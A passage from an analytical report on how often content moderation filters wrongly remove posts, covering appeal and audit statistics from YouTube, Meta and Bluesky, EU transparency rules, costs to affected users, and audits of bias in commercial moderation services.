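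Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes, down from 70% the year before. They defeated about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. Winning a dispute does not necessarily mean that the claim was wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the rightsholder who made the claim is the first to judge the dispute, and that the claim expires if the rightsholder does not respond within 30 days. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, counts disputes as resolved in the uploader's favour both when rightsholders withdrew their claims and when they did not defend them.

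Losing a dispute also doesn't prove that the claim was valid. Uploaders who appealed after a rightsholder rejected their dispute won 75% of the time in 2025. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rightsholder had to sue to keep the video down, and rightsholders did so in fewer than 1% of those cases.

Uploaders dispute only 0.51% of Content ID claims, but this is weak evidence that the claims are accurate, especially where little is at stake for each uploader. They contest 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders request through a public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the difference must come from the quality of the requests, since anyone can use the form and YouTube's reviewers believe that more than 6% of the requests falsely assert ownership. But a request through the form leads to removal, whereas a Content ID claim usually takes only the advertising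 revenue, which for many videos may be too small to be worth disputing.

### What a second review finds

A platform can estimate its mistakes without relying on appeals by having people judge a sample of its removals again. Meta has published estimates of its mistakes since late 2024. The National News Desk's *Meta says it’s moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming* (2024) reported that in December the company called its error rates "too high" and said that harmless content too often came down. Meta was removing millions of items a day that month, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale spam attacks. At two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 daily mistakes.

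Over the following months Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one layer of review before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), they had fallen by more than 75%.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first of these reductions. Mistakes can also fall because a platform removes less content, as Social Media Today points out about Meta's later figures. Meta was removing less of some kinds of content, and Engadget reports that spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025.

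Raising a threshold should also leave more rule-breaking posts up, and Meta's estimates showed small signs of this. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment also rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Prevalence stayed largely the same for most other violations. If these estimates are right, many of the removals that Meta stopped making had done little to reduce rule-breaking content.

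Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The report also states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people posted. This figure covers the same mistakes as a share of all posts rather than of removals, and it is close to a false positive rate because nearly everything people post is legitimate. The rate is low, but users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

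To estimate precision, Meta has people label samples of the content it has acted on, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. This method catches mistakes that nobody appealed, so it provides much better evidence than YouTube's reinstatements. But Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that the labellers also make mistakes and that the measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions. The measure also includes decisions by human reviewers, not just filters. And because the labellers apply Meta's own policies, it misses faults in those policies, as with "shaheed".

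The apparent improvement from the early estimate of one or two mistakes in ten to the later figure of about one in ten may partly reflect a change in what Meta counted. The early estimate left out large-scale spam attacks, and Meta does not specify whether the later one did. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), its rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

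Outsiders can't repeat Meta's measurement because they can't see what Meta removed. Bluesky, another social network, publishes its moderation decisions as a stream of open data, so outsiders can examine them. Its moderation service labels posts, and depending on the label and the reader's settings, the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or only displays the label. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million labels the service applied to posts during 2025.

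On Bluesky, software applies the labels for sexual and graphic images. A commercial classifier scores each image on many visual features, and a set of rules turns some of those scores into labels. In the public version of Bluesky's rules, an image gets the "self-harm" label if its self-harm score is at least 0.96. The median post labelled "porn" received its label within 5.5 seconds, while the median post labelled "rude" received its label after more than eight days. Bluesky confirms in its transparency report that people apply the "rude" label.

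To measure precision, the researchers took 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 from each of nine categories. Two researchers judged whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies, and a third broke ties. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels overall, 75.5% of those applied by people, and 90.3% of those applied by software.

| Automated label | Default effect | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | Hides the post | 100% |
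| Nudity | Displays the label | 94% |
| Self-harm | Shows a warning | 92% |
| Sexual | Shows a warning | 86% |
| Graphic media | Shows a warning | 80% |
| All five | | 90% |

The last row understates how often the software is right, because the sample gives each label equal weight, while "porn" makes up nearly three quarters of the automated labels in the table. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky used each label raises precision to about 96%, which would still mean about 360,000 wrongly labelled posts in a year. Most of these errors would have put a warning or a label on a legitimate post rather than hidden it, since the researchers found no mistakes among the posts with the only label in the table that hides posts by default.

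When Singh and colleagues examined 50 of the labelled posts they had judged safe, they found film stills, pop album covers and body art that resembled self-harm. Some of their disagreements with the labels may have been their own errors, because they judged each post without seeing the conversation around it. They agreed with the labels on 91% of standalone posts but only 72% of replies. Their test could also miss some labelling mistakes, because it counted any harmful post as correctly labelled, even if it had the wrong label. One group of posts labelled "self-harm" used an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery.

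The researchers also drew 1,000 posts at random from everything published on Bluesky. They judged 27 harmful, and the service had labelled six of these and none of the other 973. The false positive rate in the sample was therefore zero, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The service's caution also meant that it missed 21 of the 27 harmful posts. In a further test, the researchers found 36 harmful images that the automated system had missed, 22 of which had scored above 0.55 on a relevant feature without reaching the threshold. With lower thresholds, the system would have caught more of these images but also labelled more album covers.

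### Lawful comments that disappear

The 99.7% figure comes from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study of whether deleted comments were legal. The research firm Analyse & Tal built a system to detect deleted comments on 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. In an article on the findings, Leuzinger describes several thousand deleted comments on pages run by media organisations and politicians.

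*Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) reports that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform, with the highest share on Facebook in Germany. Mchangama, who directs the think tank that published the study, suggests that the fines under Germany's NetzDG statute made platforms excessively cautious. He also stresses that more than 56% of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, such as support for a controversial candidate, and contained no personal attacks or hate speech.

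These figures do not measure how often filters make mistakes, because a lawful comment can still break the rules of a platform or page. If a newspaper banned insults, advertising and off-topic comments on its Facebook page, almost all the comments it deleted could be legal even if it enforced its rules perfectly. The deleted general opinions are harder to explain this way, since Mchangama argues that such comments often break neither the law nor a platform's standards. But a page can have stricter rules than its platform, and The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* reports that only a quarter of the pages and channels publicly disclosed specific moderation practices.

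The study also could not establish who deleted the comments. A filter, a newspaper's social media editor or the commenters themselves may have removed them. Mchangama replies that Meta finds most violations itself. In early 2024, it found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. That percentage covers only Meta's own enforcement, so it doesn't measure what share of the missing comments Meta removed.

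Germany's higher figure could mean that heavy fines encourage over-removal, but other explanations are possible. The lawful share of deleted comments depends partly on how many illegal comments people write. If fear of prosecution made Germans write fewer of them, that share would rise even if moderation stayed the same. Still, the study shows that much lawful speech is deleted from these pages, which matters to anyone who thinks the law should set the limits of public debate.

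### Which figures can be compared?

| Setting | Standard of "wrong" | Denominator | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Reddit communities, five years to November 2022 | Another moderator took the opposite action | All logged approvals and removals | 13.5% in disputed cases |
| Facebook and Instagram, December 2024 | Meta's policies, by its own estimate | Removals, excluding large-scale spam attacks | 10% to 20% |
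| Facebook, July to September 2025 | Meta's policies, on a second review | Removals | Under 10% |
| Instagram, July to September 2025 | Meta's policies, on a second review | Removals | Under 13% |
| Facebook and Instagram, July to September 2025 | Meta's policies, on a second review | All content posted | Under 0.1% |
| YouTube, April to June 2020 | YouTube reinstated the video on appeal | Appeals | 50% |
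| YouTube, April to June 2020 | YouTube reinstated the video on appeal | Removals | About 1.4% |
| YouTube Content ID, 2025 | The uploader won the dispute | Disputed claims | 67% |
| YouTube Content ID, 2025 | The uploader won the dispute | All claims | About 0.35% |
| Bluesky's automated labels, 2025 | Researchers judged the post safe | Sample of labelled posts, equal numbers per label | 9.7% |
| Bluesky, 2025 | Researchers judged the post safe | Safe posts in a random sample | 0 of 973 |
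| Large pages in France, Germany and Sweden | The comment was lawful | Deleted comments, whoever deleted them | 87.5% to 99.7% |

Comparisons are safest within one company's figures, when the company has used the same method throughout. Readers can compare Facebook with Instagram in the same quarter, or either platform with itself in later reports, as long as Meta doesn't change the measure. They can also compare YouTube's reinstatement rates for the first two quarters of 2020, allowing for appeals that carried over, and Content ID's dispute results for 2024 and 2025.

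The closeness of Facebook's figure of just under 10% and Bluesky's 9.7% means little, although both measure the share of a platform's actions that a second review found to be wrong. Meta's employees and contractors may judge the company's decisions more generously than outsiders would. Facebook's figure also covers everything from nudity to threats, while Bluesky's covers only five labels for images, most of which leave the post up. Weighting Bluesky's labels by how often it uses them would cut its figure to about 4%.

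Twitch's AutoMod blocked 16% of benign messages in the audit, and the Bluesky figure was zero in 973. Both are false positive rates, but many of the Twitch test messages were written to fool a classifier, while the Bluesky posts were a random sample of what people wrote. The Reddit figure can't be compared with these rates because it counts disagreements, including those in which the bot was right. The figure for deleted comments can't be compared with them either, because it would be just as high if every filter enforced its rules perfectly.

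## Why do wrongful removals go unnoticed?

When a filter wrongly removes a post, readers can no longer see it, and often only its author can complain. A violation that the filter misses stays on the site, where every reader can see and report it. Suppose that 1,000 people read an abusive comment and each has a one in 500 chance of reporting it. Moderators will hear about the comment roughly 86% of the time. If the author of a wrongly removed post has a one in 20 chance of complaining, moderators will hear about that error only 5% of the time, even though the author is 25 times as likely to complain as any one reader of the abusive comment.

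Users can't contest a removal they don't know about. In a silent removal, the filter takes a post down, or hides it from everyone except its author (a "shadow ban"), without sending a notice. The author may assume that nobody was interested. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that some companies have introduced subtler penalties that users can't appeal. It also warns that replacing human moderators with AI could make the process more secretive, so that false positives "may never see the light of day". Moderators' own records can also lack clear reasons for removals. Of the 3.7 million Reddit comments in the logs behind *The Gray Area*, only 594,000, or 16%, came with a reason that the researchers could interpret. For the rest, a moderator would often have had to guess why a colleague or a bot had acted.

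Most people who do find out about a removal don't appeal. Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, or about 41 million every six months, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decisions that eight platforms reported to an EU database in the second half of 2025. If appeals arrived at a steady rate, users contested no more than about one decision in 15.

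Some people leave the site, as newcomers to Wikipedia did after others undid their first edits, and so don't file complaints. Others complain in public, but outsiders can seldom check their claims because the post is gone. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on "technology platform censorship". Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, expected it to receive hundreds or thousands of anecdotes, many anonymous, that its staff probably couldn't verify.

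### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him. The court therefore has outcomes only for the defendants judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants. If a judge detained hundreds of harmless people, those outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

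Removed posts are like the detained defendants, while posts that a filter leaves up are like the released ones, because readers react to them and report the bad ones. Moderators have an advantage over judges because a removed post usually still exists, so a person can read it and decide whether it broke a rule, whereas no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done. But moderators mostly recheck a removed post when its author appeals or when they happen to open it, so the posts they recheck are also a selected group.

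An analyst might try to correct for this by giving more weight to appealed posts that resemble the unappealed ones in language, topic or classifier score. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses why such standard corrections often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. For example, if nobody in a group of users appeals, the analyst has no appealed posts from that group to give more weight to. The data are usually incomplete as well, since an author who appeals may know that her insult was a joke between friends, and the data don't include that information.

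Some of the remaining cases may be wrong even though nobody objected to them. The evidence comes from the Reddit logs, in which some communities' moderators seldom reversed removals for words such as "idiot". The researchers had language models predict each final decision from the comment's text. Decisions that a bot had made without dispute were about as hard to predict as those over which human moderators had disagreed. The best model scored about 0.51 on both groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 on decisions that people had made without dispute.

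If the undisputed bot decisions were all plainly right, we might expect the comments' text to show it more often. One innocent explanation is that bots also act on an account's age or low karma, or take down a whole thread, and in those cases the comment's wording has little to do with the decision. The result undermines the assumption that undisputed removals were the easy cases, but it doesn't show that many of them were wrong.

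### Twenty thousand appeals or a thousand random posts

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Authors appeal 2% of the removals, and the platform reverses half of those, so it knows of 10,000 wrongful removals, or 1% of the total. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, because the other 980,000 removals were never appealed.

| | If every unappealed removal was right | If every unappealed removal was wrong |
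|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals found on appeal | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals among the 980,000 that nobody appealed | 0 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 (1%) | 990,000 (99%) |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeals alone can't narrow the range. The estimated overall error rate is 10.8% if we assume unappealed removals were wrong a fifth as often as appealed ones, and about 3.5% if they were wrong a twentieth as often.

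Suppose the platform picks 1,000 of its removals at random, has people judge them again, and finds that 100 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points, so roughly 8% to 12% of all removals were wrong. For the appeals, people had to review 20 times as many posts, and the resulting range was 98 points wide. At two minutes a post, the audit would take one person about 33 hours. It would take no longer for 100 million removals, because the margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of removals.

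*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, points out that unrepresentative appeals give a poor estimate of the error rate but still give a valid lower bound, which can be useful. In its example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million on appeal. The platform has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%, so it has missed its target regardless of who appealed. Some reversals may have been goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence, but these would have to make up more than 36% of reversals for the errors found on appeal to fall within the target.

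A high reversal rate can reveal that a filter misses its target, but a low rate doesn't show that the filter is accurate. A platform can lower the rate by granting fewer appeals, without correcting anything. Silent removals weaken the test further. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, at most 2% can be reversed, so reversals couldn't reveal a breach of the 3% target even if every removal were wrong. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the method also gives less protection to groups that rarely appeal.

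An audit can also miss wrongful removals, because its reviewers usually have the same rulebook, training and tools as the filter's designers. If they all misread a policy in the same way, the audit will overstate the filter's precision, and the staff who hear appeals will probably reject valid ones.

An overall precision figure can also hide a high error rate in one category. If a platform made 300 million spam removals that were 97% correct and 8 million removals for violence and incitement that were 60% correct, its overall precision would be 96%, even though four in ten removals for violence and incitement were wrong. Meta estimates its mistakes separately for each category for this reason. Where it has too few samples in a category, it uses the precision of the next broader group, so an unusually high error rate in a small category could still go unnoticed.

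### Figures that improve when a filter removes too much

For years platforms mainly published figures other than the rate of wrongful removals. Meta's enforcement report on hateful conduct gives how common violations are, how much content the company acted on, what share of it the company found before any user reported it (the "proactive rate"), how much users appealed, and how much Meta restored. All of these may be useful to an operator, but some look better when a filter becomes less careful.

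Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 900 found by its filter and 100 reported by users. Its proactive rate, the share of removed posts found before a user reports them, is 90%. An engineer then lowers the filter's threshold, and it removes another 1,000 posts, which nobody had reported because they were all harmless. The platform can now announce twice as many removals and a proactive rate of 95%.

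| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Proactive rate | 90% | 95% |
| Additional violations removed | | 0 |

In early 2025, Meta reported that both the amount of content it acted on and its proactive rate had fallen across a range of policies, partly because of changes it had made to reduce mistakes. Someone who judged the company by these two measures would have concluded that its moderation was getting worse. Appeals and restorations also fell, as one would expect if mistakes had become rarer, but they would also fall if users had given up on appealing.

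Prevalence is a better measure because it is based on what users see, but it covers only missed violations. A manager with targets for prevalence and volume has a reason to lower the threshold for removal, and no figure reported alongside them shows the resulting wrongful removals.

### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than most laws by requiring platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break the indicators down by official language. Since July 2025, a standard template has included fields for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations the tool catches), along with the method behind each number. Trujillo and colleagues collected the first reports in this format, which cover the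 second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

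Taken at face value, YouTube's figures mean that its tools for user content catch about one violation in 670 and are still right 98.9% of the time. The filter that removes nothing is about as accurate, at 99%. YouTube's recall for user content may not really be so low. Its recall figure for ads is close to 100%, and Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast raises questions about how to interpret either number.

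Snapchat reported a recall of 95%, a precision of 94% and an accuracy of 84%, but these figures can't all describe the same set of posts. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of every 100 violations and misses five. At 94% precision, it also removes about six legitimate posts. Even if the set contained no other posts, 95 of the 106 decisions would be right, an accuracy of about 90%. Any legitimate posts the filter correctly left up would raise the accuracy further. The figures may come from different samples or be averages across countries.

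Wrongful removals go unnoticed partly because the law never defines "accuracy". Agarwal and colleagues find that a platform could base it on a random sample, on the outcome of complaints, or only on a description in words. The platform with 20,000 appeals could therefore report 99% accuracy, because it reversed only 1% of its removals, and it could reach 100% by rejecting every appeal. Agarwal and colleagues also observe that the law requires platforms to report what happened but not to set a target in advance, so no reported error rate counts as a failure. Before the template existed, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found that many platforms didn't clearly explain how they compiled their statistics. The template now requires an explanation, but it lets each platform choose its own method.

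Facebook's 96% also differs from the figure of just over 90% that Meta published for the third quarter of the same year. The two need not conflict, since the first covers automated removals in the EU and the second covers human and automated decisions worldwide, but seen alone, each gives a different impression of how often Facebook makes mistakes. Breakdowns by language might expose filters that work badly in smaller languages, but they are incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and several platforms reported by country instead.

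The Act also created a public database where platforms must submit a "statement of reasons" for each decision. A statement records the grounds for the decision and whether software was involved, but it doesn't include the post, so nobody can use the database to judge whether a removal was correct.

The database is not a reliable count of filters' decisions either. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million earlier statements and found that platforms had automated the vast majority of decisions, but also found significant discrepancies, which persist. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports for late 2025 but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it had acted almost instantly. YouTube reported removing user content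 about 30 million times on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database lists only about 170,000 such removals. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell from the data whether the reports or the database were closer to the truth.

### Why platforms publish so few audits

In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. They also warned against relying on reversal rates alone. Facebook's response was non-committal, and its parent company did not publish worldwide precision until December 2025.

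Reputation is a better explanation than cost for why a large company doesn't publish its error rate, since reviewing 1,000 posts takes less than a week. A platform that publishes a 10% error rate invites headlines about censorship, while a rival that publishes only the number of posts it removed looks diligent. Agarwal and colleagues expect a similar problem if regulators require companies to set targets, because companies will choose easy ones to avoid the embarrassment of missing them.

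Operators say they already check their own work, and at least some do. Meta samples removals in several languages and calculates a 95% confidence range for its estimates. Internal audits can guide engineers without being public, but the company chooses the sample size, the categories and what counts as a mistake, and outsiders can't check the result. Outsiders' access to data has also worsened in some respects. Macpherson notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study public posts, and that X restricted access to its data and raised the price.

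Operators also object that detailed disclosure helps people evade their filters. This is a fair objection to publishing word lists and thresholds and, to a lesser extent, detailed figures for recall. A spammer who learns that a platform catches half of the violations in one language and nearly all of them in another can post in the first. Precision is much less useful to him. Knowing that one in ten removals was a mistake doesn't help him avoid the other nine, so a platform could publish its rate of wrongful removals, by category and language, at little risk.

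## Who bears the cost?

An operator can keep running a filter without knowing how often it is wrong, because other people suffer the consequences of most of its mistakes. In every row of the table below, the operator chooses the threshold but bears only the losses in the last column.

| What a wrongful removal costs | Who pays | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| The post | The author and the people who would have read it | Almost nothing |
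| The account | The owner and followers | One account's activity |
| Income | The owner of the business, its staff and its customers | Whatever the business spent on advertising |
| Time spent appealing | The user | A reviewer's time, if a person reads the appeal |
| Speech that people later withhold | Those who stay silent and those who would have listened | Activity that it has no way to count |

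Users lose much more when a filter acts on an account instead of a post. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which cites reporting by the New York Times. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her she could not ask for another review. Meta also suspended the Facebook page of a small Brazilian newspaper, the Gazeta de Vargem Grande, after Meta's software classified three job listings as fraudulent. The page dated from 2011 and had 45,000 followers. The newspaper's managers said they had checked the vacancies with the companies before publishing them, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed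 journalists talking to a machine*. An error rate that counts each action equally gives the loss of such a page the same weight as the loss of a single comment.

Getting an account back takes time and often contacts. Staff at RISE, a research group, told Alajaji (2025) that trying to recover their Instagram content had taken up a significant amount of their already limited capacity. Fortune (2025) describes an abortion clinic that Meta suspended after it tried to advertise a post with a photo of the abortion drug mifepristone. The clinic won its appeal, lost the account again shortly afterwards and resolved the matter through someone it knew at Meta. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta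 employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened. If the hackers did post such material, Meta's software detected it correctly but wrongly attributed it to Rodney.

Outsiders can't tell how many bans are mistaken. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. About a quarter of the submissions to EFF's campaign against the censorship of abortion information reported losing a whole account or page. Both groups selected themselves, so neither number gives an error rate. Meta told the Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, and that its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff.

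### Groups whose speech filters flag more often

Some people run into filters more than others because their ordinary speech contains more of what the filter measures. Much of the research on this goes back to 2019 work by Sap and colleagues on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sap's team found surface features of the dialect to be more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of what the team called White-aligned English. A classifier that learns this correlation can penalise people for how they write, whatever the subject.

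Later audits have instead mostly tested whether filters flag text for mentioning a group. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services that score text for other websites. They sent about five million queries in 2024, using text from four datasets about Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim people. Half of the entries in each dataset were hateful. The table gives results for two of the datasets, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people. ToxiGen contains the machine-written statements from the Twitch audit, which have few slurs.

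| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, owned by Google's parent) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

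Results for some groups are much worse than the averages. In ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

Such gaps might arise because the harmless statements about one group are harder to judge. To rule this out, the researchers took sentences that named a dominant group and changed only the group term, replacing it with one for a marginalised group. LGBTQ terms raised the hate score in every service and every sample. For terms meaning "gay", the average rise was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for Black people and women, and terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people. Amazon's service was among the most accurate overall but had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms, so a website that chose its supplier on overall accuracy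 could easily miss this bias.

The researchers also examined 928 wrongly flagged sentences by hand. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences that merely named a group, and 1% to 7% were flagged because of dialect. These shares depend on how much dialect the datasets contain, and the audit did not report how often the services flag harmless posts in African American English, so the results don't show that the bias Sap and colleagues found has faded.

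The supplier of such a service produces the score, and the website that buys it usually decides what score triggers a removal. Perspective comes with some guidance on choosing this threshold, but most of the other services offer little. Google warns customers in its documentation that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". The person whose comment is removed has no contact with either company's engineers and may not know that the supplier exists.

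Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five systems on seven datasets, with about 544,000 short texts such as online comments and 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They tagged texts by whether they concerned any of nine groups, including dominant ones such as men, white people and Christians. Their measure of suppression is

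suppression of group *i* = (false positive rate for texts about group *i*) / (false positive rate for all texts).

A value of 1 means that texts about the group fare no worse than the rest. For systems that return scores instead of yes-or-no flags, the researchers compared median scores on acceptable texts in the same way. The table lists the worst-affected group for each system.

| System | Short texts | Longer texts |
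|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Anthropic | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

A ratio can be large because the rate it is measured against is small. OpenAI's system wrongly flagged only about 3% of the longer texts, so its ratio of 5.05 means it flagged roughly 15% of the acceptable ones about men. Anthropic's system flagged about 25% of those texts.

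The prominence of men and white people among the groups affected suggests that filters don't only disadvantage minorities. Most of the wrongly flagged film and television summaries that the researchers read involved violence, which may explain the result for men. After the researchers controlled for other features of the text, non-Christian religions were the only group for which every system showed significant suppression. The reasons for the errors also tended to follow stereotypes. Systems were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. Perspective did best overall. Proebsting and colleagues point out that its developer has worked on this problem for years, which suggests that the other companies could also reduce their disparities.

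Neither audit measured what happened to real users. A high score only silences someone if a website acts on it, and a text about Muslims may come from a Muslim, a journalist or a historian. Group members probably write about their own group more than others do, so they would encounter these errors more often. The audits didn't measure how much more often, or what people stop saying as a result. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Heung and colleagues that links the wrongful removal of disability content to self-censorship and people withdrawing from platforms.

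Both audits used English text. EFF points to research by the Center for Democracy and Technology on four languages with little training data, where moderation is persistently less equitable. The best-known figure for a language other than English is that Facebook wrongly deleted Arabic content 77% of the time. It comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. According to press accounts, the figure concerned nonviolent Arabic posts that software for detecting terrorist content deleted by mistake. It probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts this software deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%, because if Facebook had removed 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, little would have been left. On that reading, the error rate is very high, but it covers one type of filter in one language at one time and doesn't show what share of Arabic speech was removed.

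### Newcomers and throwaway accounts

Account-age and karma gates burden newcomers by design. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 legitimate posts in a month, 200 of them from accounts less than a week old, and a gate blocks every post from those accounts. The false positive rate is 2% for the forum as a whole and 100% for newcomers. Established members, including the moderators who set the gate, never encounter it.

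Karma requirements also block experienced users who have a reason to hide their identity. On Reddit, people create "throwaway" accounts to discuss subjects such as mental illness or sexual abuse without connecting them to their usual names. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) cites earlier research in which 96.3% of these accounts were used three times or fewer. Accounts used so few times have little chance to earn karma.

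Moderators do have some grounds for suspecting throwaway accounts. Guo and Caine collected 36,514 moderation records from 340 Reddit communities in 2019, along with more than half a million posts and comments that stayed up. The odds of removal were 71.5% higher for throwaway accounts, after controlling for the community's sensitivity and activity and for whether the item was a post or a comment. Only 48 of the removed items came from throwaway accounts. Guo read them all and concluded that each had broken a rule, and two assistants agreed. One item advertised a chat server for sexual pictures.

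The absence of errors in a sample of 48 removals is evidence against the view that moderators treat anonymous users unfairly, but it is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Bots made only 22 of these removals. The study also didn't measure account-age or karma requirements separately, so we can't use it to estimate how many harmless questions they blocked. The communities had all volunteered to publish their records, and those with strict requirements may be less inclined to do so.

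### Meta and the elections of 2026

In October 2026, two disputes raised the possibility that a filter's errors had disadvantaged one political side. The first concerned No Kings, a coalition opposed to Donald Trump, which held thousands of events across the United States on 17 October to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time that day. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account stayed offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. By then they had lost much of the afternoon they had been preparing for.

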